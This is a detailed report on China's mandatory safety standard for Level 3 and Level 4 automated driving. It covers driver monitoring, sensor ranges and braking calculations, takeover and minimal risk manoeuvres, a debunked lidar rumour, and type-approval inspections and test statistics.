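The UN framework also rules out reliance on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Bennett Jones. If each car kept changing its own software, test results would soon no longer apply to the cars on the road.

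Errors in simulation are harder to notice, because a simulator produces a result whether or not its model resembles the car. In the brake example, suppose the simulation assumes a switch-over time of 0.3 seconds, but the real unit takes 0.6 on a freezing morning. The car travels another 8.3 metres before it brakes, and the margin on a level road shrinks from 18.3 metres to 10. The June draft required simulation tools to agree with tests of the real vehicle. The UN rules set strict credibility criteria for virtual test tools, according to UN News (2026), and the European Union has its own criteria for assessing their results. A manufacturer can decide how large a difference it will accept, then run the same manoeuvres on the track and in the simulator. It should be wary of simulated results for conditions in which it has never made this comparison.

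A missing hazard is harder to spot, since a file can look complete when every hazard on its list has a measure and a test. The team may have forgotten an electric bicycle coming the wrong way down a slip road, or a user who climbs into the back seat to sleep. Accident records, test drivers' notes and other companies' recalls can help the team find missing hazards. So can engineers from another project, who aren't used to the same assumptions.

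The authorities are already looking for some of these failures. On 27 August 2026 MIIT and three other agencies began a one-year campaign on vehicle quality. They are checking whether companies have adequately tested driver-assistance and automated driving functions, considered foreseeable misuse of innovative designs, and kept complete logs for investigations, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

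The last common failure is to treat the file as finished once the car is on sale. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In China, MIIT is still preparing a supporting standard on the exchange and management of safety-event data, so the details of reporting may change. Companies in the pilot must already run a monitoring platform, send safety-event data to the authorities, and write monthly and annual reports. They must also immediately submit an analysis of any collision, or risk of collision, connected with automated driving.

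Besides fitting a recorder in each car, the maker has to compare the recorded data with the assumptions in its safety case. Suppose it assumed that the main braking circuit fails once in 10 million hours of automated driving. If 50,000 cars each drive themselves for 300 hours a year, they total 15 million hours, and the maker should expect one or two failures a year. If it counts twelve, chance is not a plausible explanation. The maker then has to reassess its claim about the brakes and decide whether customers may keep using the system while it looks for the cause.

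## What Level 3 carmakers must change in the car

A carmaker can check most of its Level 3 design against the standard by following one expressway journey, from when the driver switches the system on until she takes back the wheel or the car stops on its own. Most of the published figures for this journey come from the June 2026 approval draft. Sun Hang, one of the drafters, repeated a few of them when he explained the final standard to Tang in August.

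| Stage | Requirement | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | At least two indicators, in cycles of no more than 30 seconds | June draft; Sun confirmed it for the final text |
| Seat and belt | Takeover request if the seat is empty or the belt is off for more than 1 second | June draft |
| Takeover request | Stronger warning no later than 4 seconds after the request | June draft |
| Forward detection on motorways | 50 m at up to 60 km/h, rising in steps to 130 m at 120 km/h | June draft |
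| Detection to the side | 9 m on each side of the car | June draft |
| Lane change | Lateral acceleration of at most 1 m/s² | June draft |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Stop at the roadside, clear of traffic | Sun, on the final text |

Several of these numbers are older than the Chinese draft. SESEC reported in February that the drafters had closely followed the new global regulation and UN Regulation No. 157, which governs automated lane keeping. Regulation No. 157 already has the two indicators, the 30 seconds and the 4 seconds, so a carmaker that has built a Level 3 system for Europe has met them before. These numbers are also less likely than purely Chinese ones to have changed between June and the final text.

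### Switching on

Under the 2024 text, the system could start only if the driver was wearing a seat belt and fit to drive, and the car was in working order. The final standard requires the car to show whether the system is ready, active or off, according to 蔺 (2026), in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*. The June draft also required a dedicated control for switching the system on and off, as Zhang reported.

The dedicated control matters most in a car that has both Level 2 and Level 3 functions. If one stalk starts both, the driver may pull it where only Level 2 is available, see the car steer itself as usual, and start reading, leaving nobody watching the road. A separate button reduces this risk, but the carmaker also has to deal with the opposite change, when Level 3 hands control back and the car prompts the driver to continue in Level 2. The simplest design is to return the car to manual driving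 first and require the driver to switch on Level 2 herself.

The June draft required alerts to be easy to understand, unambiguous, and noticeable to the people they were meant for in every operating state of the system. Where necessary, they had to combine light, sound and touch. A small green symbol behind the steering wheel might be enough for a Level 2 driver, who should be looking ahead, but a Level 3 user may be watching a film on the central screen with headphones on. The car probably has to pause the film, show the takeover request on the same screen, and shake the seat or tug the belt.

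The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the National People's Congress published in August, would go further. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, it would require manufacturers to prevent anyone from switching on automated driving outside the system's operating conditions. A warning in the manual that the system is unsuitable for snow would not be enough if drivers could still switch it on in snow.

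### Watching the driver

While the system drives, the car has to keep checking that the driver could take over. Sun said the car must monitor whether the driver is behind the wheel and belted, and must judge the driver's fitness by at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head. The June draft also required the indicators to confirm that fitness independently of each other, according to 杭州网's *假消息！小鹏高管回应L4级强制加激光雷达* (2026).

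Sunglasses can hide the eyes from the camera, and a sleeping driver's head may stay upright against the headrest. A system that tracks the eyes and head with the same camera could lose both measurements if a hand or sun visor blocks the view. The draft's published terms do not appear to require two separate sensors, but a carmaker that uses only one should explain in its safety case what happens when the camera cannot detect the driver's eyes or head. The cautious response is to treat the driver as unfit and issue a takeover request.

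A Level 2 monitoring system can't do this job without new software. Under the Level 2 standard, the car warns drivers who take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road for 5 seconds, according to the car columnist 车德钢 (2026) in *脱手五秒就报警*. Level 3 drivers are free to do both, so the system has to accept a driver who is looking at the central screen and reject one who has fallen asleep in front of it, even if both are facing the same way.

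The interior hardware may cost a Level 3 maker little extra, since the Level 2 standard is already leading carmakers to put infrared cameras in ordinary cars. 车德钢 cites an industry estimate that the monitoring equipment and a tamper-proof data recorder together cost at least a few hundred yuan per car.

At 120 km/h, a car travels a kilometre in the 30 seconds between checks on the driver. If she nods off just after one check, the car may cover that distance before the system detects it. This is tolerable only because the car is still driving itself. It becomes dangerous if she needs to take over during that kilometre, so the system must be able to stop the car without her.

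The car must respond much faster to an unfastened belt or an empty driver's seat. It issues a takeover request little more than a second after a driver unbuckles to take off her coat or climbs into the back. This will annoy some customers, and the carmaker can expect them to look for ways round it. Some Level 2 drivers already hang weights on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. 车德钢 describes a case that the Supreme People's Court selected as guidance for other courts, in which a drunk driver fitted such a device, switched on the driver assistance and went to sleep in the passenger seat. He was convicted of dangerous driving.

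A seat sensor would have caught that man, unless he had belted a heavy bag into the driver's seat. A system that checks two indicators from the driver's face would detect the bag. Gu Jianmin, chief technology officer of the parts supplier Valeo in China, told Xiao and Ge that the rules on interaction, monitoring and user information can effectively prevent misuse. His view is optimistic, and Valeo sells such equipment. The rules will prevent misuse only if carmakers test their monitoring against people who want to defeat it.

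### Driving, and seeing far enough

The June draft required a Level 3 system to be able to follow a lane, change lanes and cross junctions other than roundabouts. Press reports gave no conditions for these requirements, but the junction requirement probably depends on where the system is allowed to drive. Expressways have no junctions to cross, and IGARR's list of the draft's contents includes a separate appendix for Level 3 on expressways. The lane-change requirement is harder to avoid. The earliest Level 3 products outside China only followed their lane in slow traffic, and a system like that would not meet it.

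The draft also required the system to anticipate risks, keep a suitable distance and adjust its speed to the danger. Where its view was blocked, for instance by a parked lorry, it had to have a reasonable way of handling hazards that might be hidden.

*L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar*, an article from the Chinese car-industry news service Gasgoo, reports that the draft set a perception range of 9 metres to each side of the car and a forward range that increases in steps as the car's speed rises.

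Chinese expressway lanes are usually 3.75 metres wide, so 9 metres from the side of the car covers two full lanes. A safe lane change requires monitoring both. If the car is moving from the right lane of three into the middle, a car in the left lane may be heading for the same gap. A system that monitored only the middle lane would not detect that car until both were already changing lanes.

The 1 m/s² limit on sideways acceleration makes lane changes slow. If the acceleration rises and falls smoothly and peaks at the limit, moving across 3.75 metres takes about 4.9 seconds. At 120 km/h the car travels about 160 metres in that time, which is further than the required detection range of 130 metres. A car that first detects an obstacle at 130 metres therefore can't reliably avoid it with an ordinary lane change and has to brake.

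### Can the car stop in time?

The deceleration of 5 m/s² in the published figures is almost certainly a threshold for emergency braking, not the braking power that the car must have. In UN Regulation No. 157, braking at more than 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which the system may use only when a collision is imminent. The Chinese drafters worked from that regulation, so the number probably has the same meaning in their text. A carmaker should confirm this in the definitions of the final version, because it affects the design. A threshold would limit the braking that the system may plan for in normal driving to 5 m/s², while a required capability would be easy to meet, since an ordinary car on a dry road can manage 8 m/s² or more.

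On that reading, the detection distances should let a car stop for a stationary obstacle without an emergency manoeuvre, and they barely do. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres a second, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 111 metres to stop. That leaves 19 of the 130 metres, which the car covers in 0.6 seconds. The table also shows harder braking on a dry road and weaker braking on a slippery one.

| | From 60 km/h | From 120 km/h |
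|---|---|---|
| Forward detection distance | 50 m | 130 m |
| Braking distance at 5 m/s² | 28 m | 111 m |
| Left over at 5 m/s² | 22 m, or 1.3 seconds | 19 m, or 0.6 seconds |
| Left over at 8 m/s² | 33 m, or 2.0 seconds | 61 m, or 1.8 seconds |
| Left over at 4 m/s² | 15 m, or 0.9 seconds | None; 9 m too short |

In those 0.6 seconds, the sensors have to detect the obstacle, the software has to determine that it is real and in the car's lane, and the brakes have to build pressure. If the brakes need 0.2 seconds, the software has 0.4 seconds, or 12 images from a camera that takes 30 a second. Waiting for more images would reduce false alarms, such as braking for the shadow of a bridge, but the car would travel another 3.3 metres before braking for every extra tenth of a second.

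A carmaker can give the system more time before it has to brake by fitting longer-range sensors or lowering the car's top speed. At 120 km/h, a system that needs a full second before it brakes must have sensors that reach at least 144 metres. If they reach only 130 metres, it should drive no faster than about 113 km/h. Sensor range therefore limits the top speed that the carmaker can defend in its safety case.

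Comfort is another reason to exceed the minimum. According to 车德钢, the Level 2 standard requires a system travelling at 80 km/h to recognise a stationary obstacle 120 metres ahead and brake smoothly to a stop, which takes a steady deceleration of about 2.1 m/s². To stop as gently from 120 km/h, a car needs 270 metres even if it reacts at once. A Level 3 car that could detect obstacles only 130 metres ahead would meet the draft's figure, but it would have to brake hard enough to throw its passengers forward when it reached the back of a traffic jam at that speed.

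Bad weather reduces how far the sensors can detect obstacles, and the draft required the system to compensate. If spray cuts the detection distance to 80 metres, a car that reacts in 0.6 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² has to slow to about 90 km/h to be able to stop in time, or to about 80 km/h if the wet road allows only 4 m/s². The system must therefore continuously estimate its detection distance and tyre grip, because a fixed speed for rain would be too fast in a cloudburst and needlessly slow in a drizzle.

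### The takeover request and the handover

Some takeovers are predictable. For example, a system approved only for expressways can prompt the driver to take over when her exit is still three kilometres away. Others are needed without warning, such as when roadworks have wiped out the lane markings.

Either way, the request has to become more insistent within 4 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 133 metres. The system might start with a chime and a message, then add a louder tone, a vibrating seat and brief braking. Under the 2024 text, the driver normally had at least ten seconds from the start of the request before the minimal risk manoeuvre began. If the final text keeps that period, a car at the same speed would travel at least another 200 metres between the stronger warning and the manoeuvre.

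A car travelling at 120 km/h that detects an obstacle 130 metres ahead would reach it in 3.9 seconds, before the takeover warning had to escalate. A Level 3 carmaker therefore can't rely on the driver to avoid a lorry lying across the road. The system has to brake by itself, and may ask the driver to take over once the car has stopped. Takeover requests are useful for conditions that the system can predict, or in which it can still drive safely for ten seconds.

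Roadworks may belong to either group. If the markings fade over several hundred metres, the car can follow the vehicle ahead while it waits for the driver, but it has no time to wait if a barrier blocks the lane just beyond a bend. Map data and messages from the road operator could turn some surprises into planned takeovers, but the safety case also has to cover out-of-date maps.

When the driver responds to a takeover request, the system must not give up control too early. Accidental contact, such as a knee brushing the steering wheel or a hand touching the indicator stalk while reaching for a cup, shouldn't count as a takeover. In a careful design, the system waits until the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road, and reduces its steering force gradually as the driver starts to steer. The carmaker should test this with people who have been reading or dozing, because its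 own test drivers expect the request and will respond faster than customers.

The June draft required a system that detected a collision while active to alert the people in the car. The alert had to continue at least until the system switched off or someone acknowledged it. A driver who was asleep during a light impact would then know that something had happened. Liability for a failed handover falls under other laws.

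### If nobody takes over

If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre and must reach the roadside. A car that simply stopped in its lane would be much easier to build, but on an expressway it would leave a sleeping driver in the path of lorries.

How hard it is to reach the hard shoulder depends on where the car starts. From the left lane of a three-lane carriageway, the car has to move right twice and then cross onto the shoulder. At the gentle rate set by the lane-change limit, these three movements take about 15 seconds, or about 330 metres at 80 km/h. The car also has to wait for a gap before each movement, and it must do all this without help. A maker could reduce the problem by keeping its system out of the left lane except to overtake.

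Where a tunnel or bridge has no shoulder, the system may have to continue slowly to the next lay-by, if it still can, or stop in the right lane with its hazard lights on. The maker should identify these stretches of its approved roads in advance. It may be better to exclude a four-kilometre tunnel from the operating conditions and ask the driver to take over before it.

The car may also be performing the manoeuvre because something has broken. The draft therefore required redundancy in steering, braking, power supply and control, so that a single fault would not prevent the system from reaching a safe state. This is probably the largest hardware change for most carmakers. If the power steering fails in a Level 2 car, the driver can still turn the wheel by hand, but in a Level 3 car with a sleeping driver, a second motor winding or steering unit has to turn the wheels, and it needs its own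 power supply and a controller.

If the main computer crashes at 120 km/h, a backup computer has to steer the car across two lanes. The backup needs sensor data to do this, and it would lose any data routed through the main computer, so at least some of the cameras or other sensors must be connected to it directly.

### The lidar rumour

On 19 June 2026, three days after MIIT released the approval draft, a video blogger said the draft set a "red line" for hardware. According to the post, Level 3 cars would need both cameras and millimetre-wave radar, Level 4 cars would also need lidar, and makers that rely on cameras alone could not apply for Level 3 approval. The post correctly gave the draft's proposed start date, 1 July 2027, which probably made the rest more believable.

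Yu Tao, a vice-president of XPeng, called the claim fake news that evening. He wrote that the document was public and didn't contain the word "lidar". He explained that the standard sets a level of safety and lets companies decide how to reach it, just as the battery safety standard doesn't specify a battery chemistry.

XPeng has an interest in the matter because it has moved entirely to camera-based driving systems, but others checked the text too. According to 九派财经's *L3必须双冗余、L4必须加激光雷达？小鹏副总裁辟谣* (2026), a reporter found neither "lidar" nor "millimetre-wave" in the draft, and nothing in the drafting notes to support the claim. Gasgoo did its own review, found no clause on sensor hardware, and suggested that the blogger had confused two kinds of redundancy. The draft required backups for steering, braking, power and control, but had no clause on combining a camera with a radar.

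These checks concern the June draft. MIIT's summary of the final standard, which 蔺 reproduces at length, contains no sign of a hardware rule either, but a company should still search the final text before placing a large sensor order.

A camera-only car can get approval if it passes the simulation, track and road tests (Ian, 2026, *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*). The maker still has to show that cameras can meet all the performance thresholds.

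One difficulty is detecting small objects at long range. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 120-degree field of view has 32 pixels per degree. A piece of tyre 30 centimetres high at 130 metres spans 0.13 degrees, so it appears about 4 pixels tall. A second camera with the same number of pixels across a 30-degree view shows it 17 pixels tall, which gives the software much more detail. A camera-only car that drives at 120 km/h will probably need this second camera, and its maker has to prove that the software recognises objects that were not in its training data.

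A lidar measures distance directly by timing a pulse of light, while a camera system has to infer it from the image. If the camera system overestimates a distance of 130 metres by 10%, the car has 13 metres less than it calculated. It covers those 13 metres in 0.4 seconds, out of the 0.6 seconds available.

The maker also has to consider what could make every camera fail at once, such as low sun, fog or an unlit lorry at night. More cameras of the same kind don't help much against these, but radar still works in fog and lidar supplies its own light. A camera-only maker could fit better cameras and headlights, slow the car, or prevent the system from operating in such conditions. The last option is legitimate as long as the system recognises the conditions in time, but a Level 3 function that switches off at dusk will be harder to sell.

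Makers that add radar or lidar need to show instead which sensor the software relies on when the camera shows an empty road but the radar detects an obstacle. Sensor neutrality doesn't exempt either group from having to prove its system, although camera-only makers have fewer independent sources of evidence.

### What the buyer must be told

A carmaker also has to explain the system to the people who will use it. According to Zhang, the June draft required instructions that the public can get at, in addition to the vehicle's manual. They had to describe:

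- what the automated driving functions can do, their automation level and their limits;
- how the user switches the system on and off, takes over or intervenes, and what happens in a minimal risk manoeuvre;
- how the system behaves when it can't avoid a collision.

The last item may cause arguments inside the company, because engineers and lawyers will both want to choose the wording. If the car always brakes in its lane and never swerves, the maker must be willing to publish that.

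Reports differ on how freely manufacturers can choose where to disclose limits. SESEC writes that they must use dashboards, websites and other channels. In the Chinese summary that 蔺 reproduces, manufacturers "may also" (还可) use the website and the in-car display besides the manual. Most likely, the information itself is compulsory and the manufacturer chooses where to put it. Using both the website and the display costs little and removes the doubt.

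Information that matters on the road is better shown on the display than in the manual, since few people read manuals. Drivers who never received a manual, such as the owner's husband or the second buyer, will also see the display.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists training among the requirements of the final standard. Carmakers should plan for users to complete it before first switching the system on, and to reconfirm what they learned after a certain period or a software update. They should take the exact interval from the final text. The training could be a short film and a few questions on the central screen, linked to the driver's personal profile rather than the car so that one family member can't complete it for everyone.

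Renewed confirmation matters most after an update that changes the user's task. For example, a new version might let the system drive at night, but with a lower top speed and earlier takeover requests. Even a driver well trained on the old version will misjudge the new one. The maker already has to examine such an update for its effect on type approval, so it can decide then whether users need new instructions. It shouldn't ask users for confirmation after every minor fix, because people who see the same screen every two weeks stop reading it.

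The draft Road Traffic Safety Law would add a legal duty to train owners and the people who manage vehicles, and to supply understandable manuals and videos with the car.

### Advertising

Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT expert committee, told 蔺 that exaggerated advertising will now stop. Sun said that the standard rejects "concept hype". Both statements go further than the published requirements. The standard requires makers to give users accurate information, but no rule on advertisements appears in MIIT's summary or in the reports on the draft, and type approval is poorly suited to controlling what companies say at launch events. Much of the misleading car advertising in China has also hinted that Level 2 cars could do more than they can, and the standard does not apply to Level 2 cars.

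Other rules do restrict advertising. In April 2025 MIIT met nearly 60 industry representatives and told companies not to exaggerate, according to 车德钢. Huawei then changed "intelligent driving" to "intelligent assisted driving", and Tesla later removed "FSD" (Full Self-Driving) from its Chinese website. Since August 2026, MIIT and three other agencies have checked whether marketing matches what the product can do, as part of their vehicle-quality campaign. In September the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that provides remedies for false or misleading statements about a car's automation level or performance. The draft traffic law would forbid advertisements that conflict with the system's operating conditions.

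The standard will probably affect advertising indirectly, because once a carmaker has published its system's limits, a customer or a court can compare them with its advertisements. An advertisement that shows a driver asleep at the wheel would contradict the company's own instructions, so someone who knows the safety case should approve each campaign.

### What carmakers say about their readiness

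Public statements on readiness are thin, and most have reached the press second-hand. Internet Info Agency summarised several of them on 25 June, five weeks before the standard received approval:

| Company | Claim as reported | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| XPeng | Has disclosed internal progress on compliance | How much progress, and on which model |
| BYD | Has developed the whole system in-house and can launch compliant Level 3 cars quickly | Whether any model has passed the tests |
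| Huawei | Its ADS driving system already meets the technical requirements | Whether each carmaker's vehicle does too |
| Li Auto | Has presented its own chip for automated driving | Everything except computing power |
| Chery | Has begun working with Yinwang, Huawei's subsidiary | When a product will follow |

The agency gave no test results or documents to support any of these claims. Huawei's claim is the boldest. It is also the hardest to interpret, because Huawei supplies the driving system and other companies build most of the car. A system can meet every perception requirement and still be installed in a vehicle whose backup brakes are too weak at full load.

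A week earlier, Internet Info Agency's *China to Roll Out Mandatory National Standards for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported that BYD and Huawei had already installed the necessary hardware in vehicles and planned to launch compliant products soon after the rules took effect. This is plausible and would save time, since hardware takes longer to change than software. But the companies chose that hardware before the final text existed. Cars already sold may have the cameras and computers for Level 3 but lack a second steering unit, which can't be added by a wireless update.

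## Passing the inspection and the tests

A carmaker must pass a three-part inspection to prove that its system is ready. Inspectors review the company's safety organisation and its safety case, and an independent body then runs confirmatory tests on the vehicle. According to MIIT's announcement of 4 August, the parts follow this order and the tests build on the two reviews.

The order is sensible because testers can try only a tiny share of the situations a car will meet on the road. Once they have the review results, they can choose to test the claims that matter most or have the least evidence.

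### The three layers

In both reviews, inspectors check whether the safety case is complete and robust, among other things. It is complete if it covers every function and hazard, and robust if its conclusions still hold when an assumption changes, such as the number of passengers in the car.

When inspectors assess a company's organisation, they will probably look for what the 2023 pilot guide requires. The guide requires specialists for every stage from defining the system's functions to simulation and whole-vehicle testing, and a database of the suppliers and performance figures of the sensing, decision-making and control systems. A company can document all this and still ignore fault reports, so an inspector might pick an old report and ask who received it, who assessed the risk and which software version contained the fix.

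*安全自证成自动驾驶行业准入核心门槛* (Yin and Gong, 2026, China Securities Journal) illustrates the safety case with a company that claims its system can recognise a stationary obstacle on an expressway at night. The company has to explain how the system detects the obstacle, state which light and weather conditions its simulations covered, and provide results from track and road tests. It also has to state its sensors' range and field of view, and what the car does when the sensors age, get covered or lose performance.

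This review can also cover automated parking, although the standard does not regulate parking systems. If the parking and driving functions share controls and displays, or the user can switch between the two functions, the maker must justify that design in the safety case.

MIIT assigns the confirmatory tests to third-party test bodies, but its announcement does not specify who carries out the two reviews. MIIT grants the approval, so it will probably review the applications itself or appoint experts. A company should find out early, because it may have to show the reviewers confidential supplier material.

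### After a failure

A model that fails gets no type approval, but MIIT's announcement doesn't describe a retest procedure or limit the number of attempts.

If a car hits a dummy on an electric bicycle in a night track test, the maker could improve the software or the headlights and repeat every test the change affects. It could also lower the system's top speed at night or, if the system can reliably recognise unlit roads, exclude them from the operating conditions.

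The failure is more serious if the maker's simulation had predicted that the car would stop. Other simulated results may depend on the same faulty model of the camera, so the maker has to recheck them too. A failed review of the safety organisation could be worse still, since all the company's automated vehicle models rely on it.

### Track, road and simulation

The test bodies use GB/T 41798 for track tests, GB/T 44719 for public-road tests and GB/T 47025 for simulation. The electric-bicycle scenario that Sun Hang mentioned to Tang shows why they need all three methods.

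An electric bicycle is harder for an automated driving system to handle than a pedestrian, mainly because it is faster. A car at 50 km/h takes 2.9 seconds to cover 40 metres. In that time a pedestrian walks about 4 metres, but an electric bicycle at 25 km/h, the legal top speed in China, covers 20 metres. The system therefore has to detect the bicycle while it is still far to the side, perhaps behind a row of parked cars.

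On a track, testers can send a dummy bicycle across the car's path at an exact speed and moment, and measure how close the car comes to it. They can also stage situations that would be too dangerous to create in traffic. But they can do only a limited number of runs. If the car passes 20 runs out of 20, they can be 95% confident only that it would fail fewer than about 14% of such runs. To be equally confident that it would fail fewer than 1%, they would need 299 runs without a failure.

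In simulation, engineers can vary the bicycle's speed, angle and starting point thousands of times in a night. GB/T 47025, from January 2026, covers test procedures and the credibility of the simulation tools, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. However, a simulator contains only what its builders put in. If none of its riders carries a mattress or holds an umbrella, even thousands of successful runs don't test whether the system would recognise one who does.

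On public roads, the car meets real riders carrying loads, some of them on the wrong side of the road. Road tests can also reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a car that keeps waiting at a junction because the stream of bicycles never stops. But testers can't arrange a near-collision on a public road, and a month of driving may not produce one, so a month without incidents is little evidence of how the car handles emergencies.

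An amendment to the road-test standard, GB/T 44719, is out for public consultation. Its proposed start date is 1 July 2027, the same day GB 44721-2026 takes effect. A company that runs its road tests that spring should first compare its plan with the amendment, or it may have to repeat some of the tests.

### Sample scenarios

Beijing's official list of general test items, *智能网联汽车自动驾驶功能通用检测项目* (2022), is a useful guide to what testers look at, although it predates the national standard and applies only in Beijing. The types of scenario below come from that list, but the examples and pass conditions are invented. The real ones are in the three test standards.

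| Type of scenario | Example | Possible pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights, signs and markings | The light turns amber as the car approaches | The car stops before the line, or clears the junction if it can't stop safely |
| Obstacles and road features | A fallen box lies in the lane after a bend | The car stops, or passes it without endangering other traffic |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | An electric bicycle crosses from behind a parked van | The car doesn't touch the bicycle or swerve towards oncoming traffic |
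| Surrounding vehicles | The car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary lorry | The car avoids the lorry, and does not cut off anyone beside it |
| Takeover | The user's knee brushes the steering wheel | The system keeps driving |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | A Level 3 user ignores the takeover request | The car stops at the roadside, clear of traffic |

Beijing's list also includes vehicle positioning and automatic emergency avoidance, which testers check with the automated driving system on and off. The city's 2025 draft of a track-test standard for passenger cars, *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范*, adds tests for driverless operation and communication between the car and the cloud. An appendix covers testing at night and in special weather.

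### Which driver is the competent one?

Whether a system passes these scenarios is easier to judge than whether it meets the standard's central rule, that it must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. The rule gives no figure, so, as Yin and Gong point out, the result may depend on which driving data a company chooses and how much weight it gives to each risky scenario.

UN Regulation No. 157 contains a model of such a driver for when another car cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². Suppose a company applies these figures to an electric bicycle that appears from behind a parked van, and the company's own system needs only 0.6 seconds before it brakes equally hard.

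| | Speed on passing the van | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who keeps his speed | 50 km/h | 28.7 m |
| System that keeps its speed | 50 km/h | 21.0 m |
| Driver who slows down for the van | 35 km/h | 17.4 m |

If the bicycle appears 25 metres ahead, the system stops in time and the driver who kept his speed does not, so the company could present this case as proof that its system beats a human. But if the bicycle appears 20 metres ahead, the system hits it at about 14 km/h, while the driver who slowed down stops more than 2 metres short of it.

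Both drivers are attentive and react equally fast, but the second is better because she anticipates that a van might hide somebody. A company that models only reaction times will therefore set its benchmark too low, and an inspector should ask how the driver in its model behaves before the danger appears.

### Why distance alone rarely proves safety

The standard sets no minimum distance that a system must drive in testing. Yin and Gong expect the standard to end the industry's habit of judging companies by their test mileage, which would become one piece of evidence among several.

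Serious crashes are rare, which makes it hard to show through driving alone that a system seldom causes them. Suppose a system has on average one fatal crash per 100 million km, and that these crashes happen at random. The chance that it drives *n* million km without one is e^(−*n*/100), which is about 5% at 300 million km. A company that wants to be 95% confident that its system's true rate is lower than this therefore has to drive about 300 million km without a fatal crash.

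A hundred test cars each driving 500 km a day would need more than 16 years to cover the required distance. One fatal crash along the way would raise that distance to about 474 million km, and two would raise it to 630 million.

Even a good system would probably fail such a trial. A system with a true rate of one fatal crash per 200 million km, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of covering 300 million km without a fatal crash.

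Few companies have driven far enough to attempt the comparison. Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had driven more than 350 million km by mid-2026, over 240 million of them fully driverless, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (FintecDaily, 2026). That total exceeds 300 million km, but a person in the car may have prevented crashes during the roughly 110 million km that were not fully driverless. The driverless distance alone would give about 91% confidence, if it included no fatal crash.

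Those kilometres also come from many software versions. Each change makes the earlier kilometres weaker evidence, because the new version may have lost an ability the old one had. If the current version has driven 20 million km without a fatal crash, that distance alone supports only 18% confidence that its fatal crash rate is below one in 100 million km. The older kilometres are still some evidence, but the company has to show which parts of the system stayed the same and why the changes did no harm.

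Distance driven on city streets at 50 km/h is poor evidence that an expressway system is safe at 120 km/h. A dangerous fault also may not show up in a crash count. On 31 March 2026, for example, a number of Apollo Go cars in Wuhan stopped in the middle of the road and could not move, but nobody was hurt.

Test distance is more useful for measuring events that happen often. To show with the same confidence that needless hard braking occurs less than once in 100,000 km, a company needs to drive only 300,000 km without a case, which a hundred cars can do in six days. It can repeat this test for every major update. It still has to argue separately that less hard braking means fewer serious crashes.

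### Vague words and official discretion

Neither distance driven nor a handful of tests can establish whether a system is safe, so much depends on how inspectors judge the safety case. Sidley warned that undefined words in the spring 2026 draft, such as "reasonable" and "sufficient", could leave approving authorities considerable discretion. US law, by contrast, requires vehicle standards to be objective and specific.

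Two carmakers might submit the same evidence about braking in rain. One inspector might accept it, while another asks for a further month of wet-road tests, causing the second carmaker to miss its launch. Neither inspector would have broken a rule, so the second carmaker would find it hard to prove that it was treated unfairly.

Sidley also noticed that the few measurable limits applied mostly to Level 3, even though Level 4 has no driver to fall back on. The Level 4 section was much shorter and more general. Sidley used an AI translation, which could have blurred some terms but is unlikely to have removed the numbers.

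The later versions address only part of this criticism. Yin and Gong report that the June approval draft added minimum capabilities for different levels and road conditions, and more detailed rules on user intervention and switching between functions. But MIIT's summary of the final standard still uses the word "unreasonable" and gives no numerical benchmark for the competent driver. TechNode's notice on the release of the full text mentions no new limits for Level 4. A robotaxi company should compare the Level 4 appendix in the final text with the spring draft before assuming that either criticism still applies in full.

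Mou Ke, an engineer at the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute, a test body, is more satisfied. In *自动驾驶汽车迎来安全新标尺* (Yu and Qiu, 2026), he says that the standard unifies test methods, stops each company from writing its own test rules, and gives bodies like his a clear basis for their verdicts. He and Sidley can both be right, because uniform methods define how to run a bicycle test and when a car has passed it, but not how much evidence is enough for situations that nobody tested. Most of the discretion therefore lies in the two reviews.

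Some of the flexible wording is worth keeping, because a fixed number doesn't suit every vehicle. A detection range of 130 metres is excessive for a 30 km/h shuttle but too short for a loaded lorry on a wet expressway. Flexible wording also lets companies choose their own sensors. And if every test and threshold were fixed in advance, a developer could tune its system to a bicycle that always comes from the right at 25 km/h, and learn little about how the system handles one from the left.

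Experts also don't yet know what many of the numerical limits should be. Li Jun, the Tsinghua professor, told Yu and Qiu that several problems remain unsolved, including how to verify an AI system's decisions throughout and how to prove that ordinary people can accept the remaining risk. Setting a precise limit on something nobody can measure well would give only an appearance of certainty.

These arguments justify flexible requirements but not secret standards of proof. MIIT could keep the wording and still publish anonymised examples of evidence that inspectors accepted or rejected. It has promised to explain the standard and improve the supporting test methods.

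According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted a guide to interpreting the new UN rules in September 2026. A revision in November proposed an explanation of "real-time" driving that lets a system combine sensor data with maps. The guide isn't binding, and Chinese inspectors don't have to follow it, but it can help a company defend its reading of a requirement that the Chinese standard shares with the UN rules.

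China is also preparing its own guidance, which would be advisory. On 10 November the subcommittee for intelligent and connected vehicles published six drafts on AI in vehicles, with comments open until 10 December. One covers testing for end-to-end systems, in which a single trained model turns sensor data more or less directly into driving commands. These systems are hard to test because when a car hits a bicycle, for example, testers often can't tell whether it failed to detect the bicycle or detected it but responded wrongly.

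### The separate test of traffic rules

Carmakers will probably face another mandatory test. The Ministry of Public Security is preparing it, and it would check whether an automated vehicle obeys traffic rules. The draft of the test went out for public consultation on 3 September 2026. The draft road traffic law would make passing such a test a condition of approval.

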